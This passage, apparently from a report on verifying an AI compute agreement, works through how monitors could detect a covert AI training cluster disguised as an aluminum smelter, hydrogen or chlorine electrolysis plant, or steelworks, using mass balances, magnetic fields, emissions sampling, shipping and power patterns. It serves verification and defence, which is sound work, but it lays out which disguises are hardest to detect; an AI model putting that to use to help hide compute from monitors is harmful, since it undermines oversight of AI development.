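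The forecasters also estimated how much AI compute China could divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, if China began a competent effort one year before the agreement. Their 80 percent confidence interval was 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. Their central estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find the chips later. The covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000.

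At 1.1 kW each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would use 550 MW, within the power supply of one large smelter. The forecasters think monitors would very probably detect a project of this size. They are very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040, when their scenario includes working lie detectors for humans and much better ways to monitor AI. Neither can be relied on today. The forecasters also acknowledge that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects.

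They can accept some remaining risk because they expect a hidden project to advance slowly. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.25 percent of the world's compute in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a state using the undiscovered 1.5 percent would need more than ten years before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give the state a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, if monitors track all new chips, hidden capacity is a problem only at the start of the agreement, because no more chips can reach it afterward. The owner of the disguised smelter would have to keep the secret for a decade while its chips aged and failed, with few ways to replace them.

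Monitors would have much less time under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because 500,000 H100-equivalents could exceed its training limit in less than an hour. By the time monitors learned of the site from chip records or a former smelter worker, the state could have copied the trained model elsewhere.

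## What an aluminum smelter of the same power has to build, consume and produce

To notice what a fake smelter lacks, monitors need to know what a real one contains. Much of this is public, because aluminum producers have reported for decades how much material and power they use, and how much pollution they emit, per tonne of metal. The example here is a smelter with a 500 MW supply, which could power about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

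### From the alumina silo to the casthouse

Alumina reaches a coastal smelter by ship and an inland one by rail or truck. At a port, unloaders lift the white powder from the hold onto covered conveyors, which carry it to storage silos. According to *Primary Aluminum Production* (1998), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's handbook on industrial emissions, refineries that make alumina from bauxite ore seldom share a site with a smelter. A site that did both would also have large ponds of the red mud that refining leaves.

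The cells consume carbon as well as alumina. Their anodes, the positive electrodes, are carbon blocks that hang into the cell from above. About 95 percent of the world's aluminum comes from plants that bake these blocks before use, often in a furnace building on the same site. According to European Aluminium's *Environmental Profile Report 2018*, which uses 2015 data from the trade association's members, making a tonne of anodes takes roughly 690 kg of petroleum coke, 160 kg of pitch and 160 kg of crushed old anodes.

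Each cell is a shallow steel box with a carbon lining, full of a molten fluoride salt called cryolite at about 950 °C. Alumina dissolves in the salt. Current flows from the anodes down to the lining, liquid aluminum collects at the bottom, and the oxygen from the alumina combines with the carbon of the anodes:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

The anodes therefore burn away. Crews remove each one when about 80 percent of it is gone and send the remaining butt back to the anode plant. Every day or two, they siphon off the molten aluminum and take it to the casthouse, where workers add other metals to it in holding furnaces and cast it into ingots, slabs or long round billets.

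Fumes from the cells contain fluorides, so hoods and ducts carry the fumes to a gas treatment plant beside the potrooms, the halls that house the cells. Most modern treatment plants pass the fumes through fresh alumina powder, which absorbs the fluorides and is caught by fabric filters. The smelter then feeds this alumina to the cells, returning the fluorides to the salt they came from.

### Why the cells run in series

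Each aluminum atom has to gain three electrons to become metal, so making a tonne takes about 3 million ampere-hours of charge. Modern cells therefore run on several hundred kiloamperes. At 400 kA, with about 94 percent of the current producing metal, a cell makes about three tonnes a day. It runs at only about 4.2 volts and uses about 1.7 MW.

A 500 MW smelter has enough power for about 285 such cells. If they all ran side by side on 4.2 volts, the supply would have to deliver 114 million amperes, which is hopelessly impractical. In series, the same 400 kA passes through every cell in turn and the voltages add up:

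285 cells × 4.2 volts × 400 kA ≈ 480 MW

The rectifiers therefore supply direct current at about 1,200 volts. The other 20 MW covers losses in the rectifiers and powers the gas treatment plant's fans and other equipment.

This arrangement determines the building's shape. Large cells stand side by side about six or seven meters apart, usually in two parallel rows so that the current can run down one and return along the other. With about 143 cells in each row, the potrooms must be more than 900 meters long. A smelter with smaller cells would need more of them and might split them into several potlines.

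### What is visible from above and from the fence

The potrooms are a smelter's most obvious feature from above. They are two long, narrow, parallel halls, each with a continuous vent along its roof. Air enters near the floor, passes the hot cells and rises out through the vent. Data center halls are usually shorter and wider, and their operators control outside air much more tightly because dust and moisture damage servers.

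A rectifier yard normally stands at one end of the potrooms. For 500 MW it might have five or six very large transformer and rectifier units, connected to the first and last cells by thick aluminum conductors called busbars. A data center has to spread the same power among thousands of server racks, typically through a couple of hundred smaller transformers close to the halls. It often has a similar number of diesel generators, whereas no smelter has enough to run its potline.

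The filter houses and chimneys of the gas treatment plant stand between or beside the potrooms, with wide ducts leading to them. The alumina silos and the conveyor from the dock or railhead are also easy to recognize. A data center needs none of this equipment and has no reason to keep using a railhead or port after construction.

A smelter and a data center release heat in different places. A smelter uses a little less than half of its electricity, about 225 MW in this example, to separate aluminum from oxygen and heat the materials. Most of the remaining 275 MW leaves in hot air through the roof vents and in hot fumes through the gas treatment plant. A working smelter should therefore appear in a thermal image as two warm strips almost a kilometer long. A data center's heat leaves through cooling equipment clustered on the roof or next to the halls.

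The difference also helps analysts who count cooling towers judge how much cooling a real smelter needs. A smelter usually needs the most cooling water in its casthouse, where cooling 860 tonnes of liquid metal a day to room temperature removes heat at an average rate of about 11 MW. Rectifiers and air compressors need some cooling too, but the total should be a few tens of megawatts at most. An analyst whose estimate of cooling capacity was wrong by a factor of two would not mistake that for the cooling of a 500 MW data center. A smelter that uses seawater in its fume scrubbers, as some on the Scandinavian coast do, may have bigger pumps and pipes, but these don't look like rows of chillers.

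A monitor near the fence could also measure the magnetic field of the potline. A direct current of 400 kA running around a loop 900 meters long and 60 meters wide produces a steady field of about 13 microtesla half a kilometer to the side, roughly a quarter as strong as the Earth's own. The magnetic sensor in a phone can detect a change of that size. Some smelters have extra conductors that cancel part of the field, so its exact strength would be a poor guide to production, but finding no such field at all would be hard to reconcile with a working potline. Five kilometers away, the field would be about a thousandth as strong as at half a kilometer, and natural daily variations could hide it.

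### The mass balance for 500 MW

A supply of 500 MW delivers 4.38 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. European Aluminium gives an average of 14.8 MWh per tonne of aluminum for European smelters in 2015, 14.2 for the world and 13.6 for China, where the plants are newer. At these rates, a 500 MW smelter would produce between 296,000 and 323,000 tonnes a year, or about 313,000 at a round 14 MWh per tonne.

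These averages exclude some of the site's power use. According to the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*, the standard figure includes the rectifiers, cells and pollution controls up to the point where crews tap the metal, but not the anode plant or casthouse. Based on the European figures, the anode plant and casthouse would add about 140 kWh per tonne, or 5 MW for a plant of this size.

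The amount of alumina needed per tonne of aluminum varies much less than the amount of electricity, because chemistry sets a minimum. The International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022) puts that minimum at 1,889 kg. Plants used 1,908 kg in Europe in 2015 and 1,928 kg worldwide, only 1 to 2 percent more. The world average includes no alumina data from China, which made 56 percent of the world's aluminum in 2019, but the same minimum applies to Chinese smelters. A monitor can therefore estimate how much metal a plant can make more accurately from its alumina deliveries than from its electricity bill.

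Carbon use follows the chemistry less closely. The reaction requires 333 kg per tonne of aluminum, but European cells consumed 413 kg in 2015 and the world average was 463 kg. One reason is that some oxygen leaves the cell as carbon monoxide, which contains twice as much carbon per oxygen atom as carbon dioxide. The plant also has to make about 500 kg of anode per tonne of aluminum, more than the cells consume, because crews remove the anode butts before the carbon runs out.

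The table below applies these figures to 313,000 tonnes of metal. The ends of each range for an emission or a waste are the European and world averages for 2015. The carbon dioxide figure uses the EPA's factor of 1.54 tonnes per tonne of metal.

| Flow | Per tonne of aluminum | Per year at 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in | 14 MWh | 4.38 TWh |
| Alumina in | 1,928 kg | about 600,000 t |
| Anodes placed in the cells | 500 kg | about 157,000 t |
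| Carbon used up | 413 kg | about 130,000 t |
| Aluminum fluoride in | 16–17 kg | about 5,200 t |
| Carbon dioxide from the anodes | 1,540 kg | about 480,000 t |
| Sulfur dioxide | 7.7–12.9 kg | 2,400–4,100 t |
| Fluorides after gas treatment | 0.45–0.62 kg | 140–190 t |
| CF4 | 18–74 g | 6–23 t |
| Old cell linings | 22–24 kg | 7,000–7,600 t |

Old cell linings are a useful trace of smelting because crews have to break them out when a cell wears out, and the waste contains fluorides and needs special handling. But the amount varies from year to year. The International Aluminium Institute reported 35 kg per tonne of aluminum for 2019, almost 50% more than in 2015, and warned that the increase might not reflect a real change at the plants. The absence of this waste proves nothing at a new smelter, which would produce almost none in its first few years.

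The amount of metal leaving the site also doesn't show how much the potline produced, because many casthouses remelt purchased ingots and scrap alongside the liquid metal from the cells. In the European survey for 2015, liquid metal made up 89 percent of what went into the casthouses, and in 2010 only about three quarters. A monitor who counted trucks full of ingots would therefore also need to check that the site consumed a matching amount of alumina.

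### Ships, trains and trucks

At 500 MW the cells use about 1,650 tonnes of alumina a day, or 11,600 tonnes a week. A ship carrying 30,000 tonnes would have to arrive every 18 days, and a single silo for its cargo would be about 35 meters wide and 35 meters high. An inland smelter would need about 130 railway wagons of 90 tonnes each a week, enough for two long trains. Road delivery would take about 460 trucks of 25 tonnes each a week.

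The smelter ships about 6,000 tonnes of metal a week, enough to fill 67 wagons or 240 trucks. A plant that bakes its own anodes also receives about 2,600 tonnes of coke and pitch a week, another 100 truckloads. In total, a smelter supplied only by road would have about 800 loaded trucks a week going through its gate, more than a hundred a day.

A data center's heavy traffic comes mostly during construction. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 130 kW. At that rate, the racks for a 500 MW site would weigh about 5,400 tonnes, a little less than half of the alumina the smelter receives in a week. After construction, technicians bring in spare parts and remove broken ones in a few vans or trucks.

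How easily a monitor could see the difference depends on whether the material moves by ship, rail or truck. Satellites can photograph a ship at a dock or a line of hopper wagons, and most cargo ships broadcast their position. Trucks are harder to count, because an image shows only one moment and a covered truck looks the same full or empty. Two months of frequent pictures with no ship at the dock would be strong evidence that no smelter was operating, unless the site also had a railway. A single picture would be weak evidence, because ships come only every 18 days.

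### Fluorides and sulfur dioxide near the plant

Without gas treatment, the cells in a modern type of plant would release about 22 kg of fluoride per tonne of metal, according to the EPA. That would be nearly 7,000 tonnes a year at 500 MW. Treatment with alumina removes about 99 percent of the fluoride that reaches it, but the hoods don't catch everything, especially when crews open them to change an anode. In the EPA's figures, which are decades old, about 1.1 kg per tonne escapes through the roof and only 0.3 kg comes out of the treatment plant. Newer plants release less in total, but the roof vents are still an obvious place to look for fluoride.

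About 100 tonnes of the example's yearly fluoride emissions would be gas, mostly hydrogen fluoride. If a wind of five meters per second spread that gas through a layer of air one kilometer wide and 200 meters deep, the air downwind would contain about 3 micrograms per cubic meter, or four parts per billion. This estimate is rough because hot air from the roof may carry the gas over anyone standing at the fence. But that concentration is within the range of samplers that collect fluoride on a treated filter for a day, and close to the range of laser instruments that measure gas along an open path. Smelter operators use such lasers under potroom roofs.

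Plants near a smelter also take up fluoride into their leaves, so a handful of leaves can indicate exposure over a whole growing season, while an air sample depends on the wind that day. Data centers and ordinary power plants don't release much fluoride from the kind of salt used in smelting cells. However, brickworks, fertilizer plants and coal smoke can also put fluoride into the air, so a monitor would need samples from both upwind and downwind.

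Sulfur dioxide is much more plentiful, because petroleum coke contains sulfur, but it is less specific to smelters, many of which stand near coal-fired power plants that release the same gas. Researchers using satellite data have generally been able to detect steady sources of sulfur dioxide only above about 10,000 tonnes a year. A 500 MW smelter emits well under half that, so a satellite would probably miss it even with no other sources nearby.

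Carbon dioxide has the same problem, because if a coal plant supplied the site, most of the plume would be there whether the electricity went to smelting cells or to servers. For aluminum production in China, the International Aluminium Institute calculates greenhouse gas emissions equal to 13.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal from electricity, and 2.7 tonnes directly from making the anodes and the metal.

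Monitors also can't treat the emissions in official inventories as independent evidence. In *2.C.3*, the aluminum chapter of Germany's inventory, the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, calculates sulfur dioxide emissions from the amount of anode the smelters consume. If a plant reported anodes it had not used, the inventory would include a plausible sulfur dioxide figure that nobody had measured.

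### Perfluorocarbons as a sign of smelting

Perfluorocarbons (PFCs) are more specific to smelters. When a cell runs short of dissolved alumina, its voltage rises sharply, which is called an anode effect. Carbon from the anodes then combines with fluorine from the salt to form CF4 and a smaller amount of C2F6. The International Aluminium Institute notes that modern cells also release these gases at lower voltages, outside recognized anode effects. When it first included those emissions, its figure for world CF4 emissions rose by 41 percent.

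CF4 emissions per tonne of aluminum vary far too much between plants for a monitor to calculate a plant's output from its emissions. The European average for 2015 was 18 grams per tonne and the world average was 74. The EPA's 1998 figure, which the agency gave its lowest quality rating, was 600 grams. Unlike a data center, however, a real smelter releases some CF4.

CF4 is also easy to measure near its source, because the air normally contains so little of it. The global average in 2020 was about 86 parts per trillion. Under the same wind and spreading as in the fluoride estimate, a 500 MW smelter would add between 50 and 200 parts per trillion. Even if the plume had spread to ten kilometers wide and one kilometer deep, it would add 1 to 4 parts per trillion, and the best laboratory instruments can detect less than that. A monitor could therefore collect an air sample some distance outside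 the fence and send it to a laboratory.

This calculation uses yearly averages, but anode effects come in bursts, so a monitor would need many samples, with a record of the wind, before concluding that a plant released no CF4. Another smelter upwind would make the result useless. Chip factories also use CF4 and C2F6, but the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 is generally below 0.1 at smelters and above 0.4 at chip factories, so the laboratory can usually tell which kind of plant the air passed.

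### What atmospheric networks can locate in East Asia

Scientists already estimate these emissions from a distance. *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia* (Kim, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) used measurements from 2008 to 2019 at Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju. It linked the global rise in both gases to East Asia's growing aluminum and semiconductor industries. However, air from northwestern China, where much of the country's new smelting capacity is located, seldom reaches Gosan in a form that reveals much about its origin.

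An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, measured concentrations of the two gases at nine stations in China, two of them in the northwest. They then used a model of how air moves to find the pattern of emissions that best explained the measurements. China's CF4 emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 tonnes in 2021. The northwest accounted for about half of the increase, and the geographic distribution of CF4 emissions closely matched that of aluminum production. In the west, the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 was close to 0.1, which also suggests that the emissions came from smelters.

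The study divided China into seven regions and also mapped emissions by province. That is detailed enough to show where a country smelts aluminum, but much too coarse to check one plant. Even the 68 percent interval for the national total in 2021 ran from 7,700 to 8,900 tonnes, 600 tonnes either side of the central estimate of 8,300. At the world average for 2015, the 500 MW smelter would release 23 tonnes. Chinese smelters may release more. If all 8,300 tonnes came from about 40 million tonnes of metal, the smelter's share would be about 65 tonnes, which is still only about a ninth of that 600-tonne margin.

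Regional estimates are not much more helpful. An and colleagues found large year-to-year changes in some regions, probably because they had few measurements there, and averaged several years to identify trends. A monitor using their method would detect a missing smelter late, if at all.

Official figures could not fill the gap either. China's reports to the United Nations accounted for only 34 to 41 percent of the CF4 that An and colleagues estimated. A smelter that existed only on paper should make measured emissions lower than official ones, but here they are higher. This does not show that every reported smelter is real, because with more than half of the estimated emissions unreported, the extra gas from real plants would easily hide the absence of one false plant.

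Satellites cannot yet isolate a single plant's emissions, because they have measured CF4 and hydrogen fluoride mainly in the upper atmosphere, where gases from thousands of sources have already mixed. An air sample from a nearby road is more informative about a single plant than a national monitoring network or a satellite, but someone must be able to drive there to collect it.

### How the two loads change over time

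A potline's demand is nearly constant because its rectifiers hold the current steady. During an anode effect, one cell's voltage may jump from about 4 to 30 volts, which adds about 10 MW, or 2 percent of the total, until the controls correct it. Operators can raise or lower the current somewhat to help the grid, but a cut of more than a few hours risks freezing the cells, and restarting a frozen potline can take months. A training cluster's demand is steady over a day but can swing within a second, because its chips compute at the same time, then wait together while they exchange results or save their progress. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Failures that stop the whole run also cause sudden drops, with recovery within minutes or hours, and no smelter operator would accept such drops every few hours. Hourly readings could average out most of these differences,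 so the monitor would need readings several times a second. Even those may not reveal a data center, since many install batteries to smooth their demand, and a cluster that runs many separate jobs has smaller swings to begin with.

### What an imitation would lack and a replacement would inherit

A data center disguised as a smelter would lack the traces that come from making metal. Its builders could put up long halls and silos for a small fraction of the price of the chips, so the shape of the buildings is weak evidence that a site is a smelter. But no direct current would circle the site, no warm air would rise evenly along the roofs, and the air downwind would contain no added fluoride or CF4. The site would have no use for 600,000 tonnes of alumina a year and no metal of its own to ship. It would also need perhaps twenty times the cooling capacity of a real smelter of this size.

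Some of these absences are easy to explain at a new smelter, which starts its cells a few at a time and may take a year or more to reach full traffic in alumina and metal. During that period, it should also draw less than 500 MW. A supposed smelter that reaches full power before receiving its first shiploads of alumina would be much more suspicious than one with little traffic and a low power draw.

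A data center that replaced an existing smelter would inherit nearly all of the site's fixed features. The potrooms and their vents, the rectifier yard, the silos, the gas treatment plant and the dock would all be genuine. Old cell linings would be in a landfill, and the soil may contain fluoride from decades of smelting. An analyst with one recent photograph would have little reason to doubt that the plant was still a smelter.

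Converting a real smelter into a data center would still stop the flow of materials, so ships would no longer unload there. The magnetic field would disappear on the day the operators cut the current, and the roofs would cool within weeks. Leaves that grew the following spring would contain much less fluoride than those from earlier years. The old rectifiers would be of little use to ordinary servers, so the owner would probably have to install many smaller transformers as well as the cooling. A monitor could also compare the plant with its own past, which is not possible with an imitation smelter. With thermal images, shipping records and a few leaf samples from when the cells were running, the monitor could tell whether the plant had changed without knowing what smelters in general look like.

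## What hydrogen plants and steelworks of the same power have to show

A water electrolysis plant leaves far fewer traces than a smelter, because its raw material is water and its hydrogen is an invisible gas that may leave through a buried pipeline. Steelworks, by contrast, have to move and melt so much material that satellites can see much of the work.

### How an electrolysis plant works

An electrolyzer consists of one or more stacks, each with dozens or hundreds of thin cells pressed together. In the alkaline type, which dominates in China, every cell holds two metal electrodes in a potassium hydroxide solution, and a porous sheet between them keeps the gases apart. When current flows, hydrogen forms at one electrode and oxygen at the other:

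2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

Rectifiers supply the current, and a water treatment unit removes salts that would damage the cells. The gas leaves the electrolyzer stack mixed with liquid, so tall separator vessels draw off the gas and pumps return the liquid. Other vessels remove the remaining oxygen and moisture from the hydrogen, and compressors push it into a pipeline or tanks. Vent stacks release hydrogen during start-ups and faults. Most plants also vent their oxygen, because few have a buyer nearby.

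Public tenders in China often list this equipment. Shanghai Metals Market's *Hydrogen energy industry weekly review, 20260925-0930* (2026) describes one for a plant at Zhangye in the northwest. Its twelve electrolyzers would make 22,000 cubic meters of hydrogen an hour and draw about 105 MW. The developer also plans four spherical tanks for hydrogen and two for oxygen, each of 1,000 cubic meters. A sphere of that size is more than 12 meters across and easy to see from above. The four hydrogen tanks would hold only about five hours of output, so the plant would have to keep sending hydrogen elsewhere to stay running.

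### The balance for 500 MW

Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 26,600 ampere-hours of charge. Working cells need 1.8 to 1.9 volts, so they use 48 to 51 kWh per kilogram, and losses in the rectifiers, pumps and gas treatment bring the total to about 53 kWh.

Figures for a plant at Kuqa in Xinjiang, which belongs to the Chinese oil company Sinopec, give a similar result. Wood Mackenzie's *Hydrogen case study* reports a target of 20,000 tonnes a year at 51 percent of capacity, and Energy Intelligence's *Sinopec Completes World's Largest Electrolyzer* gives the capacity as 250 MW. Together they imply 56 kWh per kilogram. These are plans and not meter readings, so they support 53 only as a round figure. For a plant that runs all year at full power:

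500 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 53 kWh per kg ≈ 83,000 tonnes of hydrogen

For each tonne of hydrogen, the plant would use nine tonnes of water and produce eight tonnes of oxygen, or about 740,000 tonnes of water and 660,000 tonnes of oxygen in total. A neighboring plant could combine all the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air to make roughly 465,000 tonnes of ammonia, or 5.6 tonnes for each tonne of hydrogen. The designers of a very large plant at Neom in Saudi Arabia expect almost the same ratio. Arab News' *Saudi development finance fuels Kingdom's green hydrogen push, says NDF governor* gives its output as up to 600 tonnes of hydrogen a day, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia builds skills base for green hydrogen ambitions* gives it as up to 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, which works out at 5.5 tonnes of ammonia for each tonne of hydrogen.

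A monitor can learn little from a hydrogen plant's water use or vented oxygen. The electrolysis cells of a 500 MW plant would consume 2,000 tonnes of water a day, but a 500 MW data center that relied on evaporation for all its cooling could use almost nine times as much. The vented oxygen is hard to detect because air is already 21 percent oxygen.

Cooling equipment is also a weaker clue at a hydrogen plant than at a smelter. About three quarters of the electrical energy leaves the plant in the hydrogen. The other quarter, about 130 MW, becomes heat, mostly in warm liquid that has to pass through coolers. Stacks need more voltage as they wear out, and once this has raised consumption by 10 percent, the heat reaches about 160 MW. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, so its analysts could estimate 320 MW of cooling for a worn electrolysis plant and 250 MW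 for a 500 MW data center.

Leaked hydrogen would be better evidence. Clean air contains about half a part per million of hydrogen. If the plant leaked 1 percent of the hydrogen it made, and the wind spread it as in the estimate for a smelter's fluoride, the air downwind would contain about 0.3 parts per million more. Good instruments can measure that increase. Engine exhaust also contains hydrogen, so a monitor would again need samples from upwind.

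### Where 83,000 tonnes of hydrogen can go

A 500 MW hydrogen plant makes about 226 tonnes a day. A road trailer carries at most about a tonne of compressed hydrogen, and many carry a third of that, so trucking the output away would take more than 200 loads a day, which is impractical. The plant needs a pipeline or a large customer next door, and only a few kinds of customer are large enough.

Refineries use hydrogen to remove sulfur from fuels and to break up heavy oil. According to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), world demand for hydrogen passed 100 million tonnes in 2025. Refineries used 44 million tonnes of that, and the IEA estimates that they made about 80 percent of their supply on site. Deliveries to a refinery are hard to check because the hydrogen is seldom sold on a market, and the same company may own both the hydrogen plant and the refinery. Sinopec owns both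 at Kuqa, where the hydrogen replaces natural gas at the refinery, according to People's Daily Online's *China's hydrogen industry moves into large-scale commercialization* (2026). A monitor can check the refinery's gas purchases instead. Making 83,000 tonnes of hydrogen from natural gas takes roughly 300,000 tonnes of gas, so a refinery that received that much hydrogen as a replacement would buy roughly 300,000 tonnes less gas.

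Ammonia plants are easier to watch. They have their own compressors, reactors and air separation columns, and they store the ammonia in big insulated tanks at −33 °C. The ammonia then leaves by ship, rail or truck unless a fertilizer factory adjoins the site. In September 2026 a plant at Songyuan in northeastern China sent 5,000 tonnes to the port of Nanjing. A 500 MW plant would make that much every four days.

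A pipeline may be invisible once buried, but it takes a long time to build and crosses other people's land. DTT-NET's *Chinese state-owned company launches Green Hydrogen production project* (2026) describes Sinopec's plans for an 805 km pipeline and a plant in Inner Mongolia that would make 100,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year. In Germany, the utility RWE will send hydrogen by pipeline from Lingen to a refinery at Leuna, according to S&P Global (2025). A monitor can identify and question the customer at the end of each pipeline.

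### The largest electrolysis plants

Few plants come near 500 MW. The table shows the largest operating plants with usable figures and the main ones due to follow. Balkan Green Energy News' *China-based Envision opens world's largest green hydrogen, ammonia plant* (2025) gives only the ammonia output for Chifeng, so the plant's power is calculated from that. Neom's capacity comes from pv magazine's *The Hydrogen Stream* (2026), and the figures for the Spanish and Swedish projects come from El Español's *Suecia busca liderar la industria del hidrógeno* (2026).

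| Plant | State in late 2026 | Capacity | Hours at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chifeng, China | operating since July 2025 | 320,000 t of ammonia a year, or about 340 MW on average | no reliable figure |
| Kuqa, China | operating since June 2023 | 250 MW | about 450 in the second half of 2023, later about 2,200 a year |
| Lingen, Germany | first 100 MW due in 2026 | 300 MW in 2027 | none yet |
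| Neom, Saudi Arabia | commissioning, product due in 2027 | 2,200 MW | about 5,300 a year planned |
| Boden, Sweden | under construction | 740 MW | none yet |
| Huelva, Spain | under construction | 300 MW, later 400 MW | none yet |

The Kuqa plant delivered 2,010 tonnes of hydrogen between the end of June and late December 2023, equivalent to only about 450 hours at its full power of 250 MW. Wood Mackenzie describes this output as about 20 percent of capacity, but that percentage refers to the target of 20,000 tonnes a year, which assumes that the plant runs at half power on average. Bloomberg's *Sinopec says massive green hydrogen plant has boosted run rates* later reported a rate of 50 percent. If that refers to the same target, the plant was making 10,000 tonnes a year, equivalent to about 2,200 full-power hours.

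Other published figures fit the lower output. Caixin Global's *Rapid expansion of new energy hydrogen production* (2024) puts the output of Kuqa's solar panels at 600 million kWh a year, enough for about 11,000 tonnes of hydrogen, and People's Daily Online now gives the plant's annual capacity as 10,000 tonnes. Making 20,000 tonnes from those panels alone would mean using only 30 kWh per kilogram, less than the 39 kWh of energy in the hydrogen itself, so the plant would need almost as much electricity again from another source. A monitor can find contradictions like this without visiting the plant.

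### Why an electrolysis plant looks like a data center

From above, an electrolysis plant looks more like a data center than a potline does, because its stacks can stand in ordinary rectangular halls. One common Chinese model makes 1,000 cubic meters of hydrogen an hour and draws nearly 5 MW, so a 500 MW plant needs about a hundred of them, with dozens of transformers and rectifiers spread along the halls. The plant has no single kilometer-long loop of direct current, so it produces no strong magnetic field that could be measured at the fence.

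A hydrogen plant's gas separators, storage spheres and vent stacks look different from a data center's equipment, but their presence would prove little. Kuqa cost about $410 million, so two plants like it would provide 500 MW of working electrolyzers for about $820 million. At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, enough chips to use the same power would cost about $14 billion. A state spending that much on chips could afford to build a complete, working hydrogen plant as cover. Hydrogen tanks don't rule out computers either, since the IEA describes data centers that store hydrogen as fuel for their own generators.

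A fake hydrogen plant could also blame low output on problems that real plants have had. Energy Connects' *China's World-Leading Green Hydrogen Project Faces Slow Ramp Up* reported a BloombergNEF analyst's finding that Kuqa was operating at less than a third of capacity because of technical problems. One of them was safety, according to S&P Global (2024), and the plant had to cut output when its renewable supply fell below a threshold. At low power, hydrogen can build up in the oxygen stream until the mixture becomes explosive. Other plants lack customers. The Yongli plant in Ningxia ran at 30 percent load for a long time because there was no demand for more hydrogen, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Guohua Investment Yongli Hydrogen Production Plant achieves full production and full sales*. A monitor who saw no hydrogen leaving a new site would therefore have little reason to consider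 it extraordinary.

But an idle electrolyzer uses hardly any electricity, so idling can't explain a large electricity bill. A site that drew 500 MW and sold a third of the expected hydrogen would be harder to explain than one that drew 150 MW and sold the same amount. Some inefficiency is normal, but far less than would explain a two-thirds shortfall. At Yongli, energy consumption per unit of hydrogen fell by about 16 percent when the plant went from low load to full output.

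The daily pattern of power use also helps. A plant that depends on solar panels has to slow down or stop at night unless it has another supply, whereas a data center's owner wants the chips to work around the clock. But some plants have no utility that could provide the readings. China Policy's *World's largest 'off-grid' green hydrogen and ammonia plant opens in Chifeng* describes a site that takes its power from its own wind and solar farms, with a planned output of 1.52 million tonnes of ammonia a year. An analyst would have to estimate the site's power supply from the weather and the number of turbines and panels.

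The best argument against disguising a large AI data center as a hydrogen plant is that few hydrogen plants of the same power exist. The IEA estimates that the world's electrolyzers had a total capacity of a little over 4 GW at the end of 2025, equivalent to eight plants of 500 MW. Argus Media's *Green H2 electrolyser sector enters consolidation* (2026) cites the IEA's estimate that factories made less than 5 GW of electrolyzers that year, so an order for 500 MW would have been more than a tenth of world output. A monitor could ask who supplied a new plant, who buys its hydrogen and how the gas reaches them, and could do this for every comparable site in the world within months. The list of sites would include many announced projects that never go ahead, such as a 2.1 GW plant at a German refinery, whose recent cancellation pv magazine reports. Satellite images would quickly rule out sites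 where nobody has built anything.

### Chlorine plants

Chlor-alkali plants, an older use of electrolysis, pass direct current through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda, with a little hydrogen as a by-product. They use about 2.4 MWh per tonne of chlorine, so a 500 MW plant would produce 1.8 million tonnes of chlorine and about two million tonnes of caustic soda a year from some three million tonnes of salt. Most plants are far smaller. One that makes 400,000 tonnes of chlorine a year draws about 110 MW, which is still enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chlorine is a poison gas that operators cannot vent and prefer not to store, so they usually pipe it straight to a neighboring factory that makes PVC or other chemicals. If that factory stops, the electrolysis must stop too. Because chlorine is dangerous, emergency services and safety inspectors have reason to know the site, so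 a monitor has records and witnesses that an ordinary hydrogen plant may lack.

### Steel from coal

Most of the world's steel starts as iron from blast furnaces, which burn coke (baked coal) to extract the iron from ore. A second furnace then blows oxygen through the liquid iron to turn it into steel. These steelworks use electricity mainly to drive fans, pumps and rolling mills, and many generate most of it by burning gases from their coke ovens and furnaces.

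This makes a blast furnace a poor explanation for a new 500 MW grid connection. A works making five million tonnes of steel a year at 0.3 MWh per tonne averages only about 170 MW. A data center disguised as one would also need coke ovens, ore yards and furnaces as tall as apartment towers. The private power station, however, makes monitoring harder because the grid company's meters don't record what it supplies. To find the site's total consumption, a monitor has to work it out from the coal and gas burned there or read the generator's own meters.

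### Arc furnaces, which work in batches

At an arc furnace, crews load scrap, lower the graphite electrodes that strike the arcs, melt and refine the metal, and pour out the steel, usually within an hour. At 0.45 MWh per tonne, a furnace that holds 150 tonnes uses about 68 MWh per batch. If the arc burns for forty minutes, the furnace draws about 100 MW on average during that time and almost nothing for the next ten or fifteen minutes.

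Even while a furnace is melting scrap, its power draw jumps many times a second as the scrap shifts and collapses and the arcs break and strike again. Without special equipment to steady the voltage, lights in the neighborhood flicker. A training cluster's power can also swing quickly, but the cluster doesn't shut down every hour, as a furnace does for its steel to be poured. Readings once a minute would show this difference at a steelworks with one furnace, but where several furnaces run overlapping batches, the monitor would need more frequent readings.

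The declared output gives a simpler test. If an owner claimed that arc furnaces accounted for a constant 500 MW:

500 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 0.45 MWh per tonne ≈ 9.7 million tonnes of steel a year

That is more than almost any arc furnace works produces. It would take six 150-tonne furnaces running without stopping for repairs, and about 29,000 tonnes of scrap a day, which is more than a thousand truckloads. A works of normal size would account for roughly 100 MW, so the owner of a much larger data center would need a more plausible explanation for its power use.

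### Hydrogen-based steel and the plant at Boden

Such a story has recently become available. In a shaft furnace, hydrogen can remove the oxygen from iron ore and leave solid iron and steam:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

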